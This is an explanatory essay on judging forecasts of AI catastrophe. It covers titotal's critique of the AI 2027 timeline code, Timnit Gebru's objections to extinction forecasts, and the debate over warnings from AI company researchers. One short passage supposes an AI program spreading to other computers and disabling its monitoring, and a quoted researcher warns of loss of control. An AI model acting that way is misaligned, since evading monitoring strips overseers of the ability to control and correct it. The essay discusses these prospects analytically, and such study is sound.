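The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, along with the code behind its dates. Its authors said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, and almost a million visited the website within weeks. That June, a computational physicist writing as titotal criticised the code in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The physicist gives no real name and claims no expertise in AI, so readers had little except the argument by which to judge the critique.

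The code estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two models starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on programming tasks to measure an AI's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the longest tasks the AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. The forecasters started the model at a horizon of 15 minutes and assumed that it would take 4.5 months to double. They gave roughly 40% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

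titotal worked out what this version implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and even infinitely many of them take a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. An AI that could manage only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds would reach an infinite horizon on the same date. titotal accepted that a formula can be useful for a short period even if it fails later, but wanted strong evidence for such a strange curve and found very little. One argument for the curve, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, counted against it.

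titotal then ran the model backwards. It includes a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research, set at about 1.1 for 2025. Extended back to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, as though AI tools had been slowing researchers down.

Other complaints were about presentation. The more complicated model appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the dates in the code were the forecasters' own estimates. A graph that Alexander had shared as *AI 2027*'s prediction came from neither model. titotal also wrongly accused the forecasters of leaving those dates out of their write-up, which included them in a table, and apologised.

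Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecast's authors, answered in the comments. They conceded several points, withdrew the argument about release dates and awarded titotal $500. They still called their forecast the best available and challenged other people to improve on it.

AI Futures Project gave a fuller answer in December 2025. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traces the odd multiplier to a bug. Lifland had meant the code to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, but it interpolated the whole number. As a result, halfway to a superhuman coder, the code had AI making research 3.06 times as fast instead of the intended 1.87.

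Fixing that bug alone delayed the median date by about nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, also earned $500. The corrections that he and titotal prompted, along with a few small ones the authors made themselves, moved the simpler model's median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors also apologised for the graph and added a warning that the forecast depends substantially on intuitive judgement.

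They kept the accelerating curve and now say they should have given it more weight. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by this measure, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. They also expect long projects to depend mainly on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one project to the next. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Response* found this account of planning too vague, since it would also fit a colony of bacteria developing resistance to antibiotics.

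AI Futures Project answers the point about nanoseconds by saying that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle how quickly the doublings should shorten. Lifland tried to estimate this from his own experience of coding. One comparison implied that each doubling gets about 7% easier, and another implied 30%. Past data can't be used to settle it either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements about equally well, and one gives an infinite time horizon by 2030 while the other gives a few months. AI Futures Project agrees that many different curves fit.

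This exchange is good evidence for judging people by their work. An anonymous critic with no credentials in AI found a bug that shifted the forecast by nine months, and the forecasters paid for the discovery. An editor could not have used an h-index to judge this critic.

The episode also shows how much open review can miss. The bug got past everyone who read the drafts and stayed in the code while the scenario was getting most of its attention. *The practical value of flawed models* describes experimenting with the code before titotal's critique appeared and distrusting the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but still missing several of the other problems. A journal referee might well have missed them too.

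After the corrections, the main disagreement was about Lifland's intuitions, and Hanson's old objection applies here. One commenter on the critique saw a big difference between extrapolating a trend and learning that smart forecasters with a good record had found functions to match their intuitions, but still gave those intuitions some weight. Anyone who accepts the forecast because of those intuitions is relying on the forecasters' authority, even though the code is public.

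### Readers who can't follow the argument

Most people can't check an interpolation formula, and they may not notice when an argument is beyond them. A single flaw can make an argument fail, as it can a proof, and someone who has followed only half of the argument may never reach the flaw. In 2024 a reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay that popular cranks win over audiences who wrongly think they understand the technical case. Experts often explain things less well than cranks do, so they can easily lose the debate.

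Specialist commentators don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised and thanked titotal for his detailed work, but thought he sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data and objected to the word "bad" in his title. A layperson who can't follow the mathematics has to choose between these writers much as they would choose between professors. Some of Goldman's signs help here. For example, titotal let Lifland check the draft for errors, and the forecasters publicly admitted specific mistakes and said how far the corrections together moved their dates. People who behave like this deserve more trust than people who ignore their critics, but both sides here behaved well and still disagree.

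Another weakness of open comment is that commenters may share the author's assumptions. On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, users who have earned more votes can cast stronger ones, so established members have more say in which posts get attention. But these readers also upvote some criticism. titotal's critique had 286 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, a high score for an attack on a forecast that many of them admired.

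But some of them also cared about *AI 2027*'s effect on the public. One critic of the model was torn because the scenario had at least made "good propaganda". Another commenter replied that misleading people is wrong even for an important cause. Lifland hesitated to add a prominent warning because he feared that people outside the community would dismiss the forecast altogether. He admitted that this might be motivated reasoning, and the warning was eventually added. A referee with no stake in the public's reaction would have had less reason to hesitate.

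Eight of the 17 specialists McLean interviewed called the field too insular. Two of them complained that AI safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss the concerns of AI ethics, even though both groups want independent audits and better testing. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, said that computer scientists get human values wrong because they don't consult social scientists. Ajeya Cotra criticised groups such as MIRI for keeping results secret. Unpublished research gets little criticism, and outsiders can't judge researchers by work they haven't seen.

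Four interviewees said that people in the field don't think independently enough. Turner worried about "hero worship" of leading figures, and McLean names Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom among the people others defer to. This finding is uncomfortable for a community that learned from Yudkowsky's essays to put arguments before authority. By Goldman's test, such deference also makes agreement among independent researchers weaker evidence.

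McLean acknowledges that his interviewees weren't a representative sample. All of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. His counts are also minimums. Eight people raised insularity, but the other nine may not have thought to mention it. Still, the interviewees had good reason to think well of their own field, which makes their criticisms more believable than the same complaints from a rival.

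### Journals and conferences

Two of the interviewees wanted more contact with universities. They said that much AI safety research appears only on LessWrong or its specialist sister site, the Alignment Forum. Posting there is faster than publishing in a journal, but the work gets less expert review and its average quality suffers. The field also misses out on talented people in the rest of machine learning.

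Experiments on existing models have made that contact easier, because a conference referee can assess an experiment in a way that nobody can assess a story about superintelligence. METR, an independent nonprofit, had not had its study of time horizons peer reviewed when titotal wrote, but NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, later accepted it. That gives outsiders a better reason to trust METR's measurements. It doesn't give them a reason to believe that each doubling will be 10% quicker than the last, because that assumption isn't in METR's paper.

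## Timnit Gebru and the critics who reject the forecasts

titotal and the AI Futures Project argued about how to forecast advanced AI. Timnit Gebru, who also works outside universities and AI companies, thinks forecasts of an AI catastrophe have no real basis, however carefully people make them. She and her allies also say that the forecasts draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. And they say that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, has disreputable origins. Critics often make these claims together, but someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

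### Gebru's career

Gebru was born in Ethiopia in 1983 and fled to the United States at 15, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Alternativer Nobelpreis geht an KI-Expertin aus den USA*. *Warnings Ignored*, a newsletter profile from She Writes AI, lists nearly a decade in Apple's hardware division and a 2017 Stanford doctorate in computer vision, the study of how computers can interpret images. At Stanford, she and her colleagues trained a neural network, the same broad type of system as today's language models, to recognise cars in 50 million Google Street View images. They used the cars to estimate incomes and voting in American neighbourhoods.

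In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The worst system, IBM's, was wrong about 34.7% of the dark-skinned women, while none was wrong about more than 0.8% of the light-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test a year later, all three companies had reduced their error rates for dark-skinned women, with IBM's falling to about 17%.

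Gebru joined Google in 2018 and co-led its ethical AI team. In 2020 she, Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, not about human extinction. They warned that ever-larger models use a lot of energy and learn prejudices from internet text that nobody can properly check. They also warned that readers take fluent text to be meaningful when the model has only put together likely sequences of words, as a parrot might.

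Google and Gebru disagree about how her job ended that December. Gebru says managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She says she replied with conditions and said she would arrange a leaving date if Google couldn't meet them, and Google fired her. Google said she had resigned. taz's *Kämpferin für eine bessere Technologie* gives both versions and reports that more than a thousand employees then accused the company of discrimination and demanded an explanation. N+'s *Exempleada de Google que Critica Perjuicio de la IA* reports that the jury of the Right Livelihood Award attributed her departure to her refusal to retract her findings. Time's *Timnit Gebru* also says Google fired her.

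Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant research and fell short of the company's standard for publication. The paper passed peer review at a computing conference and appeared there in March 2021.

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) a year after leaving Google. According to taz, DAIR aims to build an alternative to AI designed around large companies and their profits, by involving people those companies rarely consider. One early project used satellite images to map South African townships and study the lasting effects of apartheid.

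Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) names Gebru as one of that year's four laureates and commends her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". The prize is often called the alternative Nobel. Its citation doesn't mention existential risk, so the award, like Hinton's Nobel, doesn't qualify its recipient as a forecaster of extinction. She has also written *Deep Unlearning: The Rise of AI and the Radicalization of a Tech Idealist*, which MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* describes as a personal account of the industry.

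### Whether the forecasts have a basis

In an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru says that when she tells journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist", they ask how she knows. She answers that they are asking the wrong person, because the people who claim that such a machine is coming should have to show that it is.

Gebru is right that anyone who announces a 20% chance of extinction should give a reason for the number. But according to Democracy Now!, she also calls claims of existential risk overblown. If she means that forecasters are more confident than their evidence allows, she can defend that criticism without making a forecast of her own, but if she means that the danger is small, she needs evidence for that too.

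Gebru's allies Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* together, go further than she does and see no grounds for expecting an apocalypse, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). Bender co-wrote the parrots paper with Gebru, and Hanna worked with Gebru at Google, resigned after she had gone, and now directs research at DAIR. Because of these ties, Goldman's test of independence would count their shared view as closer to one opinion than to three.

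Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and his colleagues coined the term in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and Bender says they needed a label that would cover a mixture of problems and appeal to a funder. People now use it for chess programs, software that predicts protein shapes, face matching and chatbots. Progress in one of these needn't mean progress in the others, so a forecast of what "AI" will do by 2035 can be too vague to test.

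Many newspaper headlines deserve this criticism, but the better forecasts mostly don't, because they specify which systems they mean. *AI 2027*, for example, is about language-model agents that write code, and it defines a superhuman coder precisely enough that titotal could find mistakes in its calculations.

Bender and Inie (2026) argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" make software seem more like a person than it is. They revive advice that the computer scientist Drew McDermott gave in 1976 to researchers who called a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He told them to rename it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something.

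McDermott's advice is useful for testing forecasts. Without the word "want", someone who predicts that a future system will want power has to explain what in its training would make it gather resources or resist being switched off. But some predictions don't depend on such words. The software behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would still have broken in if engineers had called it G0034. A prediction that a program will spread to other computers or disable its monitoring is about what the program does, and it can come true whether or not the program understands anything.

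Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a stronger argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which is that nobody can properly test the safety of a machine that is supposed to do everything. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for and the conditions in which it should work, and such a machine has no such description. Gebru had argued for bringing this engineering practice into AI in 2018, when she and colleagues proposed that every data set should come with a datasheet, like those that list the voltages and temperatures an electronic component can stand.

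If they are right, that is a good reason to be afraid of AGI. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and want governments to stop anyone from building it. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on systems with defined tasks instead. Both pairs oppose building AGI, although Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as a real prospect and Gebru and Torres as an imaginary one.

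A critic can also dismiss the risk while thinking highly of the technology. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he still calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" popularized by science fiction. He won't rule it out, but puts it in the same class as an alien invasion. Unlike Gebru, he is giving a rough estimate. His comparison is poor, though, because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, while nobody is working to bring about an alien invasion.

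### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

The pause letter of March 2023 called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Its first footnote cited the parrots paper as evidence of "profound risks". Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a public statement a few days later. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them. But they thought fear of a hypothetical apocalypse overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose what they train on and to answer for what their products do.

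The statement was a little unfair to the letter, whose signatories did ask whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and called for liability for harm caused by AI. But the letter didn't mention the low wages of people who label training data, which were one of the main complaints in the statement.

Gebru made similar points in interviews in 2026. According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti, she told CNN that talk of autonomous machines and rivalry between states draws attention away from discrimination and unexplained automated decisions. MDZ reports her complaint that politicians act on company press releases without consulting mathematicians, and that the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking, though it gives no dates to check this against. She told Democracy Now! that the result is "regulatory capture", meaning that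 the companies end up writing their own rules.

The distraction claim depends on the idea that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three preregistered experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines and then asked what worried them. The headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its current effects on society, or described its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harm. Every group was much more worried about immediate harm than about catastrophe.

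That is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry to share out. We can't infer much from it about Congress, where a committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for hiring software. An experiment with a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Erich Grunewald examined whether concern about existential risk had drawn attention away from AI's present harms. He compared trends in AI policy, web searches, social media followings and funding as existential risk became a prominent topic, and found little sign that it had. His readers had a stake in that conclusion, and the figures are hard to interpret because ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular at once. AI ethics could have gained attention and still received less than it would have without the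 talk of extinction.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a more concrete example. It restricts AI in hiring and policing, and requires the developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This shows that lawmakers can address both subjects in one law, though a single example doesn't show that they usually do.

On this evidence, the claim is probably false about public opinion and unproven about legislation and funding. In any case, it can't support Gebru's view that the forecasts are baseless, because it depends on that view. If there is a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, a senator who spends time on it isn't distracted, so calling that time wasted assumes the risk is negligible.

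### The ancestry of AGI

Gebru's 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, is mostly about money. She argued that a few very rich donors had funded a research programme meant to save humanity from AI, and that the programme had helped create companies racing to build the systems the donors said they feared.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind the funding. TESCREAL stands for seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and Extropians were Californian transhumanists of the 1990s. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, while cosmists hope to spread minds through space. The last three are Rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism, and longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what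 we do now.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and a vision of utopia that grew out of eugenics, the campaign to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who helped popularise the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres believe that the effort to build AGI continues the old habit of ranking people by intelligence, and that it harms marginalised groups and concentrates power while its leaders speak of safety and benefit to all.

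Some of the links are documented. The founders of DeepMind, for instance, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a book on OpenAI, has reached a related view from her own reporting. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she describes "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley and says that the concept of AGI has no scientific grounding. She also quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That definition is loose, but it describes something people could measure.

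The published replies object to the bundle itself. In 2023, James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared an earlier version of the argument to a conspiracy theory and said it left out transhumanists on the political left. In Asterisk magazine in 2024, Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, objected that the acronym treats loosely connected groups as one movement. All three are defending traditions they sympathise with, but they have a point, because some people in the bundle want to build AGI as quickly as possible and others want to ban it.

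Even a fully accurate history of the ideas behind the forecasts would not show that the forecasts are wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation. Researchers now use correlation to measure discrimination, and its origin does not make it less useful. Likewise, the mailing lists Yudkowsky belonged to in the 1990s do not determine whether his predictions are right.

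The worry also has sources outside the bundle. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1960 that people who build a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure it has the purpose they really want. According to Bender, McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to distinguish his project from Wiener's. Hinton and Bengio came to the subject after decades of work on neural networks, so a history of transhumanism can't explain their worry.

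Gebru and Torres's history gives another reason to doubt that worried people reached their opinions independently, because those people share donors as well as forums. It also draws attention to the values behind a P(doom). Someone who doesn't care whether our descendants settle other galaxies will see less potential to lose, and may give a lower figure than Bostrom even if they agree with him on every fact.

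Gebru told Duran a story that raises a similar problem of definition. In 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he feared AI when climate change was surely the existential risk. He answered that climate change wouldn't kill every human, but AI could. If "existential" means extinction, Musk had a fair reason for setting climate change aside, but he gave Gebru no reason to think AI would do worse. She also told Duran that billionaires imagine such threats because their wealth protects them from ordinary ones, which may explain their fears but doesn't help determine whether Musk is wrong.

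### Bender's complaint about the news

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old whom Ball calls a junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and his warning made headlines around the world. Ball was dismayed that journalists rarely asked where Coxon's claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology know best. The *Newsnight* presenter Victoria Derbyshire could only say "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton told the programme that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable".

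Bender, whom Ball quotes, was complaining about this habit when she remarked on how the news constructs expertise. An interviewer who introduces Hubinger as an AI expert and then asks him for the probability of extinction assumes that someone who knows how to train a language model also knows how civilisations end. Interviewers often don't ask the obvious next question, how he arrived at 10%. Viewers who hear several such interviews may conclude that extinction forecasting is a science and that these figures are its findings.

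In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender also complains that the media present only two positions, that an all-powerful machine will be good for us or that it will be bad, and that nobody looks for anything in between. She says "doomers" and "boosters", who promise that AI will solve everything, tell the same story, since both say that such machines are inevitable and close.

Coverage since September gives her some support, but her description doesn't fit the most prominent doomers. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade people not to build superintelligence, which would be pointless if they thought it inevitable. Ball's headline claim, that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on the public, has a similar fault. The earlier warnings he lists came from Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom worked for an AI company at the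 time. It would be more accurate to say that the industry adopted the story and made it far more famous.

Journalists treat the critics much as they treat the doomers. El Español's headline calls Bender an expert in AI, and its first question to her is about apocalyptic warnings. She is a computational linguist, well qualified to discuss what language models do with words, but she has no special knowledge of pathogens or cyberwarfare. A reporter who took her advice would say what each guest has studied and ask how it bears on the claim, whichever side the guest is on.

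### Whether Gebru's view should carry weight

Gebru's views deserve different weight depending on whether she is estimating the risk, criticising other people's estimates or helping to decide what to do. Most of the arguments about her apply to only one of these roles.

Gebru gives no probability, but people sometimes mistakenly treat her as though she had said zero. The middle of Hinton's range, 15%, and LeCun's 0.01% average about 7.5%. Adding Gebru as a zero lowers the average by a third, to about 5%. An accurate survey would record her as declining to answer.

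Her opponents' most serious charge is that she and her co-authors underrated language models, which is also relevant to forecasting. Sam Altman mocked the parrots paper in 2022 by tweeting that he was a stochastic parrot. A 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller is stronger evidence for the charge. In it, they imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on desert islands, without ever having seen the things their words refer to. Bender and Koller argued that if one of the islanders wrote that a bear was attacking and asked how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus couldn't give useful help. Language models trained on text have since become good at answering that kind of question.

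Gebru didn't write the octopus paper, and most of the parrots paper is about costs, prejudice and misleading fluency, problems that remained when the models improved. But she seems slow to credit the improvements. MDZ reports her view that OpenAI uses advanced mathematics to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence. In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI says the unchecked results could contain errors, and none of this amounts to superintelligence. Still, a valid proof is an achievement whatever OpenAI's reasons for announcing it, and anyone who expected language models to produce only plausible-sounding text would have forecast the past few years badly.

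Gebru has a stronger claim to expertise as a critic. Her doctorate and her Street View research gave her contributory expertise in machine learning, so it would be unfair to say that she doesn't understand how neural networks work. She can't inspect the newest models from outside the companies, but most professors can't either. And a critic doesn't need to practise the method she criticises. Buolamwini and Gebru used good photographs and a fair way of counting errors to show that three companies' face classifiers failed on dark-skinned women. They didn't have to build a better classifier, and the companies then improved their products.

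*Gender Shades* reported measurements that anyone could repeat, but when Gebru criticizes the forecasts, she writes about eugenics and billionaires' motives without identifying a mistake in anybody's estimate. titotal's bug report weakened *AI 2027* more than a history of transhumanism could. Her argument that nobody can test an all-purpose system for safety deserves much more attention than the ancestry claim, partly because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the people who want to build one.

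Gebru has the same say as anyone else on what to do about AI. According to Fakti's summary, she told CNN that treating AI purely as a matter of national security can remove it from public debate, and that citizens should help decide which technologies people build and who answers for them. The people DAIR works with may also have knowledge that officials lack, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did. Someone wrongly refused a job or a benefit by a faulty system has seen how it fails in use, which its designers may not have. That experience should count for a good deal when a legislature writes rules for such systems, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligence could kill everyone.

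## The case for listening to researchers at AI companies, and its limits

Unlike Gebru and most professors, company researchers can examine the newest AI models before their release. They also see internal test results and learn of failures their employers may never announce. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote an open letter, covered in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*. They said that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do, and that nobody can rely on the companies to share it.

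Some insiders have also risked money to speak, which makes their warnings more believable. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. According to Astral Codex Ten, refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), which draws on months of conversations with dozens of people inside AI companies, calls it "reckless" to ignore researchers who have seen unreleased models. It also acknowledges that their warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". Anyone who accepts both points has to take the warnings seriously without being able to check them.

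### Coxon's resignation and the responses

Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from a vast amount of text, for three years, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior colleagues who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race", while OpenAI's had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Fortune, 2026).

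Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate, above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), also agreed. He wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In ABC Color's *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026), he says developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise build the technology.

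Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board the same week. According to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, he said he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. In late July, more than 1,000 employees across the major AI companies had already signed a petition for a mechanism to slow AI development.

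On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop". He described Coxon's post as fears of data centres and of change gathered into "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market and cooperation between companies and government could limit the harm.

Michael has reasons to dislike the warning. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he leads the Pentagon's effort to get the military using AI faster. He also helped lead its failed negotiations with Anthropic over limits on military use, after which the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain threat and Anthropic sued. A bad motive wouldn't make him wrong, though. The bigger weakness of his remarks is that he explains why people might be afraid but doesn't address what AI systems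 can do.

### What "the people building AI" believe

Coxon could report what his colleagues had told him, but his sentence sounds like a claim about everyone in the industry. The best-known people who backed him, Hubinger and Marks, both lead safety research, and Zeteo notes that some of the other company staff who agreed with him online also had "safety" in their job descriptions. People often take such jobs because they are already worried, so their agreement is weak evidence of what engineers who work on other things believe.

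Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*, an Albanian account of a BBC report, describes how the BBC spoke to several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and who doubted that AI would cause mass death. Some replied only "Lol" or "Haaaaaa". A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought the fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail or evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. But Hubinger doesn't think this is inevitable either. If he did, his figure would be close to 100%.

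Rishub Jain worked at DeepMind for seven years and founded an AI safety research company in the summer of 2026. He said that people in the industry were joking partly because the idea that AI might kill everyone was so old, and that nobody at the AI companies had suddenly realised it the week before. That is compatible with Coxon's claim. Someone who has believed for years that AI might kill everyone could easily laugh when the rest of the world finds out, so we can't count every "Lol" as disbelief.

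Sara Hooker, who used to work at Google and co-founded the AI company Adaption, told NDTV that extinction from AI "isn't a credible risk" and asked why the debate was so fixed on one future event instead of on evidence. She pointed out that Sam Altman had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that the model now seems quaint. That false alarm is a fair reason to treat new warnings with caution, though OpenAI's stated worry in 2019 was mostly that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam.

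Coxon's claim is false if he meant everyone who builds AI, because Hooker builds it and thinks the risk isn't credible. If he meant many of the people he worked with, he, Hooker and the BBC's interviewees could all be right. Coxon also wrote that AI "could" kill us all, and someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can agree with that.

The July petition at least provides a number, but it was about slowing AI down, which someone might want because of cyberattacks or lost jobs. The companies also employ many more than 1,000 people, and we can't infer what someone thinks from a missing signature. The introduction to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, an interview with a journalist who has reported on the AI companies from the inside, makes a more careful claim than Coxon did. It describes "many" researchers as expecting mass job losses and "some" as thinking their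 technology might kill everyone. The public evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than "some" about the second belief.

### The objection from interest

Critics often say that the companies benefit from these warnings. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), a piece for the campaign group Pull the Plug, accuses companies of "criti-hype", meaning that they exaggerate the danger of their products to make them sound powerful, and therefore useful to businesses. The timing of Hubinger's post also made people suspicious. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), it came weeks before a share listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

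Others, such as Bender, suspect that the companies are drawing attention away from labour exploitation and environmental damage. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her. Scott Alexander thinks the most popular suspicion is that, if AI is this dangerous, governments may trust only a few large companies to build it and shut out their rivals.

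Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the doom arguments "sci-fi" in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* and says they help the leading companies "recruit certain types of folks". Unlike the charge of cynical marketing, his theory implies that many of the staff are sincere, since the stories attract recruits who believe them. If he is right, Coxon described his colleagues accurately, but they agree largely because people who already believed in the danger chose to work there, and the work itself may have taught them little about it.

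### Alexander's reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026), Alexander calls all the corporate-plot stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's outsiders include Hinton, Bengio and former company staff such as Kokotajlo, as well as academics in a large survey. How academics and company staff compare depends on whom the surveys ask, but some people with no shares to sell clearly believe in the risk. The companies may still have a commercial reason to publicise it, as a firm that sells burglar alarms profits from talking about burglary, but that wouldn't show that the risk isn't real. One of Alexander's outsiders, Christiano, had joined OpenAI's board five weeks earlier, though he had been giving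 high estimates since at least 2023.

The point about company leaders is stronger. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman were both worried before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so they can't have invented the worry to raise the value of their companies. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a conversation in October 2013 in which Amodei, who wasn't working in the technology industry at the time, discussed strategy for AI safety with Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an employee at OpenAI, Amodei said he worked mainly on safety and hoped that AI organisations could be made to cooperate. Altman wrote in a blog post in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

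But this evidence that Amodei is sincere also makes him less useful as an inside witness. If he was already worried in 2013, the unreleased models of 2026 can't have first convinced him. People whose opinions changed after they saw something inside a company would be more informative. Alex Turner may be closer to that kind of witness. He told McLean that one of Bostrom's central warnings about training rested on a mistake, so he doesn't accept every argument for doom. Yet he left Google DeepMind in June 2026 over concerns like Coxon's, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*.

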